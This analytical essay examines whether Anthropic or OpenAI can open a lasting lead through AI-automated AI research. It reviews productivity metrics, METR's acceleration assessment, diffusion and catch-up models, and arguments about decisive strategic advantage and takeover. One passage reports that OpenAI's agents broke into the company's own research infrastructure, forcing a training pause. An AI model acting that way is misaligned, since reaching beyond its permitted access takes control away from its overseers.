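The secrets that came out in 2026 had been kept only briefly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the official announcement, and both companies kept the October proofs secret for ten days. These cases can't show how long secrets usually last, because nobody can count the ones that haven't come out. Still, if OpenAI or Anthropic had a large hidden lead in November, it must have been holding back a much better model while releasing one that only tied with its rival's. A company might do that to conceal its lead, but it would give up a lot of revenue in the most expensive race in the industry's history.

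## AI doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

If a company opens a large lead over a rival with as many chips, the cause will probably be better methods found by its AI systems. The company finishes a strong model and gives it to its own researchers before anyone else can use it. The model writes code, runs experiments and repairs failed training runs, so the researchers find improvements sooner. They put those improvements into the next model, which is even better at research. This can all happen before a rival has either model. If each round makes the leader's research faster relative to the rival's, the rival may never catch up.

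The extreme version of AI doing AI research is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. No company is known to have reached that point. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems do much of the work that people specify, but people still decide what is worth doing. Even this partial automation could produce a runaway lead if it sped up one company much more than the others.

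### What Anthropic has measured

Automation at Anthropic has gone furthest in engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, that share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output was already climbing in 2025, so the two comparisons can't both come to exactly eight.)

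Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI systems can write longer code than people would, and engineers now ask for things that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent that long on it without Claude, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

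Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose that coding and other work matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Producing eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of that code is padding, output only doubles.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in a March poll of 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the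 answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Tests with a fixed goal are more objective. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. These results show that Claude now does this kind of experiment much better than a person. They don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

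Claude has also run a whole project. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weak model's performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

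A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic looked through records of researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

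Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly, which favors the model. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. In an even mix, a model whose suggestions were better 64% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second would do better than the researcher 42% of the time. It would be a poor replacement for the researcher but a useful second opinion, if the researcher could recognize the better idea.

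### OpenAI's agents and the work left over

OpenAI measures automation by comparing its agents' total running time with its researchers' working time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the agents' total was lower until June 2026, but by mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

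Running time measures effort, and three agents working all day don't necessarily achieve as much as three people. The number of experiments each active experimenter runs is a somewhat better measure, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so automation isn't the only cause of that record. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these figures.

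Speeding up only some parts of a job limits how much faster the whole job can get. If agents make 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and don't affect the rest, a project that used to take 100 days takes 46, which is a little over twice as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, the project would still take 40 days.

Engineers at Anthropic now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff come up with more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

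OpenAI's November update also found uneven results. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. An agent that watches training runs overnight saves a researcher a lot of tedious work, but it doesn't help much if the project is waiting for difficult code.

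Chips are another limit. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59%, but computing for other models rose 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. If that is normal, more agents would partly just add to the backlog.

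### METR's evidence that progress has sped up

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its investigators interviewed Anthropic staff and saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained capability about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. It also reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

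Outsiders can't check the claim about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but that explanation is hard to maintain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forum user found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Anthropic could get a jump once by training a much larger model, which any rival with enough chips can also do, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead for as long as it lasts.

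Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The calculation uses "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

1. Suppose that more chips and better methods each double effective compute once a year, for two doublings in total. To get four doublings a year from the same growth in chips, methods have to contribute three. They must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
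2. Finding better methods takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, three times the progress from the same chips takes 3², or nine times, the labor. Twice the progress takes four times the labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labor has to keep rising. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about 12 times, but their agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the estimate can't be evidence that it did, and the staff reports have the same weakness as the March poll.

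The reverse calculation gives a more modest result. If the extra code that Anthropic's engineers produced in the spring was worth 2.8 times the labor, then methods improved √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast, and overall progress was about 1.3 times as fast, at the very bottom of METR's range. This estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding, and Anthropic's models have improved since the spring. Even so, eight times as much code is compatible with a fairly small acceleration.

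AI progress can double in speed for reasons other than AI doing the research. Frontier progress had already sped up from about 8 ECI points a year to 15 in April 2024, when AI systems did very little research. Reasoning models followed that September, and reinforcement learning became a major new source of gains. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It didn't find a similar speedup on WeirdML, whose tasks give models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

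### Longer tasks and lower loss

METR also measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Anthropic's article, written in the summer, said the doubling time had fallen from seven months (a little over threefold growth in a year) to roughly four (eightfold).

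Most of the acceleration therefore came before the latest update. Anthropic's examples don't show steady acceleration either. Its best models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, a 22-fold increase followed by an eightfold one. Three models are too few to establish that progress slowed, but they show that the choice of dates can change the apparent trend.

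These tests also leave out much of what makes a good researcher. METR separately asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Once agents do most of the coding, good judgment may become the scarcest part of research. If it does, the length of the coding tasks that models can complete will become an increasingly poor measure of the loop's speed.

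In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

A backlog of human work could have caused much of this. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once, and it came out close to the point where the line bends. If OpenAI fixed its training problems and then applied everything it had learned, loss would have dropped quickly even without much help from AI. This explanation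 is plausible. If it is right, the drop should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Capability did not improve seven times as fast either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use long series of output tokens, so a model that predicts the next token much better may not gain as much when it has to work through a problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. The hypothesis would explain why OpenAI's loss data break from their trend while the ECI and METR's capability index do not.

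### When the loop would speed itself up

A company can become twice as fast at research and then stay at that speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even without more chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. Davidson works at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

Better models provide more research labor. That labor increases the total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments. The extra effort then produces better models. The effects of these three stages multiply, so a weak stage can cancel out gains from the others.

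The table traces one doubling of effective compute through the loop, using invented numbers and assuming a fixed number of chips.

| Invented case | Doublings of labor | Doublings of total effort per doubling of labor | Doublings of effective compute per doubling of effort | Doublings after one full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chips limit experiments more | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
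| Good ideas become harder to find | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the last number is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer unless the company adds chips or people. The same AI researchers could therefore set off either runaway progress or only a temporary burst.

Davidson concluded from METR's report that the first stage is much stronger than expected, because a moderate gain in capability produced a great deal of useful labor. Davidson's view of the third stage changed less. New methods such as reinforcement learning had produced more progress than expected for the effort put into them.

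The second stage is the most uncertain. Some economists had argued that extra labor would achieve very little unless the supply of chips grew faster too. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of progress rules out the strongest version of that view, but that chips could still become a serious limit later. OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more experiments than their chips can run, which fits his view. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case a fixed supply of chips would slow their discovery.

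Each pass through the loop also takes time. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. A good idea that comes a week after such a run starts may have to wait for the next one. Companies can avoid some of the delay by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning or better tools. But as long as the largest gains need a new run, a rival has a few months to respond to each gain.

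Davidson still considers runaway acceleration uncertain, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without it.

### Whether one company gets the benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both automating their research, but their figures can't show which is further along because one company counts lines of code and the other counts agents' working hours. A lower loss at one company doesn't mean it has a better model either, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which Anthropic doesn't have.

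Results on the ECI are more informative. In February 2026, the two companies were almost level, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2. They were level again in November, at around 174. If Anthropic had advanced by 29 points a year, roughly its recent pace on its own version of the index, while OpenAI had continued at 15, Anthropic would have led by about ten points by November. OpenAI must have sped up about as much as Anthropic did, whether through its own automation, a larger training run or what it learned from others.

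Even if both companies speed up together, a small lead could still matter more, because the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in points. If OpenAI stayed two months behind Anthropic, it would trail by 2.5 points if both advanced 15 points a year, and by almost 5 if both advanced 29 points a year.

The lag grows only if the leader gains more from automation than the follower will when it reaches the same level. Two companies with similar models and similar numbers of chips have no obvious reason to differ in this for long, but a developer with far fewer chips would likely gain less. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to carry out experiments, so even if that developer built a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, it could run fewer copies, and each copy could do fewer experiments.

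Money limits developers in the same way if they rent a model instead. If 100 researchers each used $600 of AI a day for 250 working days, they would spend $15 million a year, which many followers could afford. At $7,000 a day each, they would spend $175 million. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users now reach $23,000 a day. OpenAI can supply its own researchers at cost, while a follower pays retail prices.

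Automation therefore seems more likely to separate a small leading group from everyone else than to separate OpenAI from Anthropic. But it can also slow the leaders down. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its own research infrastructure, so it shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A follower with weaker agents is less likely to need such a pause. The interruption was too short for OpenAI to lose its place at the frontier, but a long one could have that effect. Anthropic similarly argues that if only one company paused voluntarily, another would become the front-runner.

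### Building on the leader's model

A follower can also skip part of the loop simply by buying access to the leader's model. A leader might use its first model to help build a second, and the second to help build a third. Once the leader sells access to the third, a follower can use it as a research assistant to build the fourth. The follower gets much of the benefit of two rounds of automated research without paying for them, and it might even finish the fourth model before the leader does.

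A follower can ask the leader's model to find a bug in its own training code, suggest an experiment or speed up a calculation. Unlike distillation, this doesn't require training on the model's answers. Such uses would be hard to detect even if the leader's terms banned them, because a competitor's training code can look much like any other customer's.

The follower can pay to use the leader's third model, but it doesn't have the model's weights or the methods used to train it. If the follower's own best model is only as good as the leader's first, it still has to find the improvements that went into the second and third. Help from the third model would make that easier, as would knowing that the improvements exist. But the leader would meanwhile be working on a fourth model, with the same help and usually more chips. Stealing the weights would remove much of the follower's disadvantage.

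A leader can also keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much of the best model each customer can use. The AI assistant a follower uses for research would then always lag behind the leader's.

The advantage of using unreleased models has sometimes been small. In METR's chart, two unreleased Anthropic models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay puts the differences at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. A follower that bought the public model would have given up very little capability. However, each pair may be different versions of the same underlying model, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for several months before customers could buy a model of that class.

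Both companies have become more open about how fast they are moving than about how they do it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that OpenAI's loss data would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days later. Rivals can learn from these curves that faster progress is possible, but not which experiments produced it. Anthropic removed the kind of evidence that might have helped them from METR's report.

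As AI gets better at research, a leading lab gives up more by selling access to it, especially when chips are scarce, because serving customers uses chips that could run experiments. Automating research could therefore both speed up the leader and slow the diffusion of AI, although Anthropic and OpenAI both need the revenue for now.

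## Simulations of when a lead fades and when it grows

Automated research, revenue, chips and diffusion all affect one another, so it is hard to tell from any one of them whether a lead of a few months will fade or grow. Two mathematical models from 2026 combine them. One follows two competing economies for 20 years, and the other is the full version of Gan's gap equation, which also shows how long a leader could stop and still be ahead.

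### A leading economy and a following one

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models when a head start in AI becomes a permanent economic lead. The model assumes AI can do any job a person can. It tracks the gaps between two economies in technology (how much a given amount of work produces), deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and hardware (the chips and data centers that run it). Together, these gaps determine the income gap.

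Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Equal economies have a gap of 0, and a leader with technology twice as good has a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Once any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change each year like this:

change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λ₂ × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − penalty if deployment outruns hardware

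change in hardware gap = λ₃ × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The three λs determine how each gap would change by itself. A negative λ makes its gap fade, and a negative λ₁ has the same effect as diffusion in Gan's equation. The other coefficients connect the gaps and create three feedback loops.

- **Self-improving AI.** If better AI helps to build better AI, λ₁ can be positive, and the technology gap then feeds itself.
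- **Learning from deployment.** Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). With plenty of hardware, this loop makes a lead grow if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂.
- **Reinvested profits.** A richer economy buys more hardware (μ), which lets it deploy more AI and learn more from doing so (β). When hardware limits deployment, a lead grows if β × μ is greater than λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

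When all three λs are −0.2, each gap would fade by about a fifth a year if left alone. The lead then grows only if learning from deployment, measured by the product of β and ρ, exceeds 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though AI does not improve itself and every gap would fade on its own.

A shortage of chips can reverse that result. With μ at 0.05, the threshold for reinvested profits is 0.03, but β × μ is 0.015, so the lead fades. β would have to be above 0.6 for the lead to grow. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the growth of the income gap but can't prevent it.

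The economies converge below the thresholds, and the lead compounds above them. In the long run the lead grows extremely fast because the gaps are logarithms, so doubling the income gap squares the ratio of the two incomes. A leader five times as rich as the follower becomes 25 times as rich after one doubling and 625 times as rich after two. Sytsma acknowledges that if diffusion got stronger as the gap widened, some of these leads would fade and the rest would level off at a very large gap.

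### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About 21% of runs converged. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs the lead compounded, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

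A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. The coefficients determine whether a lead grows, and the head start mostly affects how large it gets in 20 years.

The lead compounded in 79% of runs, but that share depends on the range of λ₁ tested, so it doesn't estimate how likely a compounding lead is. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assumed self-improving AI, and in this model any positive λ₁ makes the lead compound. Among the other runs, more than half converged, and only about 5% (82 runs) reached a hundredfold gap. Almost all of those 82 came from reinvested profits, while learning from deployment alone produced two.

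The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion. The result, about 0.53 log units a year, is a steady extra speed, like the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research in Gan's equation. But the model multiplies it by the gap, so the leader's extra speed grows as it pulls ahead. The two versions give the same extra speed only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The gap can settle if the extra speed is steady, but never if λ₁ is positive.

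Even at the other end of the range, −0.30 a year, diffusion is less than a quarter as fast as Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, or about 1.28 a year. Sytsma based the range on the rate at which past research loses value, around 15% a year. At that rate a gap takes more than four years to halve, compared with six and a half months at Gan's. This comparison is rough because the models measure capability differently. But if λ₁ were −1.28 in the example above, the threshold for learning from deployment would rise from 0.04 to about 0.26, and the lead would fade instead of growing.

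### Why early action pays more

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips and slows its reinvestment. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt its AI. Without these measures, all of the runs tested had reached a hundredfold gap. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the measures kept that gap from opening by year 20.

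| Measures | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting early helps the follower because a cut in the growth rate has more time to take effect. Suppose the logarithm of the income ratio grows 20% a year and the follower can cut this to 15%. If it acts when the leader is five times as rich, the leader becomes 100 times as rich in 7.0 years instead of 5.3. If it acts when the leader is only 1.5 times as rich, this takes 16.2 years instead of 12.1, a delay of four years rather than less than two. The follower can also afford less later on. Once the leader is 100 times as rich, a tenth of the leader's annual income equals ten years of the follower's entire output.

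Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than the strength of the measures. The simulations support this fairly well for self-improving AI, where strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of runs if it started early and in far fewer if it started late. Without self-improving AI, strength seems at least as important. Strong denial worked about three times as often as weak denial from the same starting point, and starting somewhat later made little difference to its success rate.

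### When the players are companies

Sytsma's model describes economies, and several of its links work differently for companies. A country's spending on hardware depends largely on its income, but a company can buy chips with investors' money long before it earns any, as xAI did, so a follower with low revenue isn't necessarily stuck behind. Investors can also pull out of a follower much faster than a country's tax base can shrink, and customers can switch to a better model within days.

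Diffusion is probably faster between companies than between rival countries. OpenAI and Anthropic hire from the same pool of people, use similar suppliers and can try each other's products on the day of release. Learning from deployment may be weaker, because serving customers takes chips away from research.

A company also has fewer ways than a government to hold a leader back. It can't impose export controls on a rival, though it can lobby for rules that hurt one. Its most direct options are to raise more money, copy faster or sell a similar product for less. Lower prices reduce the profits the leader can reinvest, as does giving away a model's weights. These options work best while the follower's model is still good enough to take customers from the leader.

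Reinvested profits therefore seem unlikely to open a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both have large revenues and investors willing to pay for more chips. Rivals' reinvestment is a greater threat to a company such as DeepSeek, which has few chips and limited access to new ones.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If a leader stops improving its models altogether, perhaps to make them safer, the follower still advances through its own research at a speed *a* and still copies a share δ of the remaining gap. Gan calculates how long the follower takes to catch up.

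1. The gap now shrinks by *a* + δ × gap each month.
2. This is the same as δ × (gap + *a*/δ), so the quantity gap + *a*/δ shrinks at a constant percentage rate.
3. If the gap was G when the leader stopped, then after *t* months it is (G + *a*/δ) × e^(−δt) − *a*/δ.
4. Setting this to zero and solving for *t* gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / *a*

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In the earlier invented example, the follower gets 1 point a month from diffusion and 0.25 from its own research, so u is 4 and the catch-up time is ln 5 / 0.125, or 12.9 months.

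That is twice the calendar lag of 6.4 months, because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. After 6.4 months, it has closed only 5.5 of the 8 points and must make up much of the rest through its own research. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in exactly 6.4 months. A leader considering a pause therefore has more time if its rivals are mostly imitators.

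To put numbers on this, Gan uses two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. If both developers' research speeds are constant, a catch-up time of twice the lag implies a u of about 3.9, which means that diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, research speeds up over time, and the same two targets give a δ of 10.6% a month and an initial diffusion share of 81%. (The simple formula would turn those values into a catch-up time of about 16 months. The follower's accelerating research cuts it to 12.)

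The 81% therefore follows from the two assumptions and is not a measurement of how much followers copy. It is also sensitive to them. With a 12-month catch-up time and constant speeds, a four-month lag would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes its proposals as tentative, and the group spent less than a week on them.

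The time a follower needs to catch up can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. Gan considers an agreement in which both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it could put more chips into its research.

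### Why the lag has a limit

The gap equation showed that the lag can't settle above 1/δ as long as the leader keeps going. The case of a follower that does no research of its own shows why. At Gan's rate, its level at the end of a month is roughly 10.6% of the leader's level plus 89.4% of its own level a month earlier. That earlier level was itself a mix of the leader's level at the time and the follower's level a month before that, and so on back, so the follower's present level is a weighted average of all the leader's past levels.

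Levels from the last six months get about 47% of the weight, those from the six months before that get 25%, those from the preceding year get 20%, and everything older gets 8%. The weighted average age is 1/δ, or 9.4 months.

If the leader advances at a steady speed, its level over time forms a straight line, so the average of its past levels equals its level at their average age, and the follower is exactly 9.4 months behind. If the leader is accelerating, the line curves upward, so the average is higher than the leader's level 9.4 months ago and the lag is shorter. Any research the follower does itself shortens the lag further.

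The table applies this to three leaders that each now gain 1.25 points a month and have followed the same pattern for a long time. The follower only copies, and δ is always 10.6%.

| Leader's speed | Calendar lag (months) | Capability gap now (points) | Capability gap in two years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9.4 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Doubles every year | 7.5 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Doubles every six months | 6.4 | 5.6 | 90 |

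In the last row, the gap grows 16-fold in two years while the follower stays 6.4 months behind. So with a constant δ, even explosive progress by the leader can't keep increasing the follower's lag in time, although it can make those months matter far more.

A follower that starts out more than 9.4 months behind will take a while to come within that limit. If every advance took three months to reach the follower, perhaps because the follower needed a new training run, the limit would rise to 12.4 months.

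The result also requires that the leader never slows down. If the leader stops, a follower that only copies approaches the leader's level but never reaches it. Two years after the leader stops, the follower has closed 92% of the capability gap, but the leader passed the follower's current level almost 25 months earlier, so the calendar lag has more than doubled.

If a follower's lag keeps growing while the leader maintains its speed, the likely cause is therefore weaker diffusion. The lag has to grow for long enough to rule out ordinary waits between releases. It also has to exceed the limit of 1/δ, because a follower whose own research stops will drift toward that limit even if diffusion is unchanged.

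Some developers have already been further behind than Gan's rate allows. Meta's lag reached 19.5 months in February 2026, and the French company Mistral's reached 17.8. The ideas that kept Moonshot within about six months were presumably available to Meta too, so δ depends on both how much leaks out and how well a developer uses it.

### How the limit depends on the scale

The calendar lag doesn't depend on the spacing of points on a capability scale, because it only requires knowing when the leader was at the follower's level. But δ does depend on the spacing, because it is a share of a distance.

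For example, a follower that only copies and stays 9.4 months behind a steady leader has a δ of 10.6% in ECI points. The same two developers can also be compared by the length of task their models can complete. If every five ECI points double that length, the leader's task length doubles every four months and is about five times the follower's. To keep growing at the leader's rate, the follower has to close only about 4.2% of the gap in task length each month, so the formula 1/δ gives a limit of 24 months. The actual lag is still 9.4 months, which is below this limit because the leader is accelerating on the task-length scale.

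If there is a scale on which δ stays constant and the leader doesn't slow down, the lag is limited on every scale, but there may be no such scale. Gan's index runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. There is no particular reason to expect its 10.6% to hold for ECI points, so the figure of 9.4 months is an illustration.

### Whether gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead

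Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one AI developer could gain the power to take over the world even without a sudden breakthrough. During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could probably have defeated them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that size are common in technology. A developer could maintain its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

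Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that the mistake was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. By analogy, if two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

The same thing can happen in Sytsma's model. If each economy's technology improves itself at the same rate and neither learns from the other, the gap between them grows in proportion to its size. This is what a positive λ₁ means, so the model classes the lead as compounding, even though the follower reaches every level a fixed number of months after the leader. Sytsma's equations track only gaps, so this case looks the same in them as one in which the follower is also falling further behind in time.

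A lead measured in time shrinks when shared research speeds everyone up. If a leader is 12 points ahead when everyone gains one point a month, it has a 12-month lead. If public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, the same 12 points are a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader would need to be 120 points ahead to keep a 12-month lead. Kokotajlo's example assumed that the leader made only 10% of its new discoveries itself and got the rest from public sources. At the frontier in 2026, leaders probably make a much higher share of their discoveries themselves, since the leading companies do a lot of research and publish little of it. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years could still gain a decisive lead.

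Another objection to the 2019 argument is that hoarding is expensive. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up revenue from selling access, which it could spend on chips and other people's inventions. It has to rely on investors' money, which buys a shrinking share of the world's chips if the rest of the economy is growing fast. A company that trades with everyone also makes its trading partners richer, so it can't easily outgrow them all. According to the review, Kokotajlo was responding to Paul Christiano's picture of gradual progress, and Christiano thought that a major country could pull ahead decisively but a company could not.

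However, a company can sell a technology without sharing it. Anthropic sells Claude's answers but keeps the model's weights, training methods and full reasoning to itself. Selling the answers leaks some knowledge through distillation, but the revenue also pays for chips. The objection is a good reason to expect leaders to keep selling something, though not necessarily their best models. It doesn't show that the sales will help followers more than they help the leader.

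### Whether trailing firms try harder

All these models treat research effort as a given, but companies choose how much effort to make. Economists have long disagreed about whether a leader or a challenger has more reason to innovate. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a month, and a better AI model would raise this to $150 million. If a challenger built that model first, the two would share the market, with the challenger earning $60 million and the leader $50 million.

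The leader gains $50 million by building the better model, less than the challenger's $60 million, because the new product partly replaces the leader's old one. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) credits this "replacement effect" to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962. But if the challenger is about to succeed, the leader is choosing between $150 million and $50 million, so it has $100 million at stake. The paper traces this second effect, preemption, to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery in 1982.

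Uncertainty weakens preemption, because a leader that isn't sure anyone will succeed soon can keep earning from its old product. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that the existing leader then wins the next patent less than half the time, and concluded that lasting monopoly was much less worrying than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

Evidence from computer disk drives, where firms competed to store more data in the same space, mostly supports Reinganum. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, set out to explain why established drive makers had innovated more slowly than new entrants. But *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* found that leadership persisted in mature generations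 of drives, where small firms licensed their innovations. In newer generations, small firms sold their innovations themselves.

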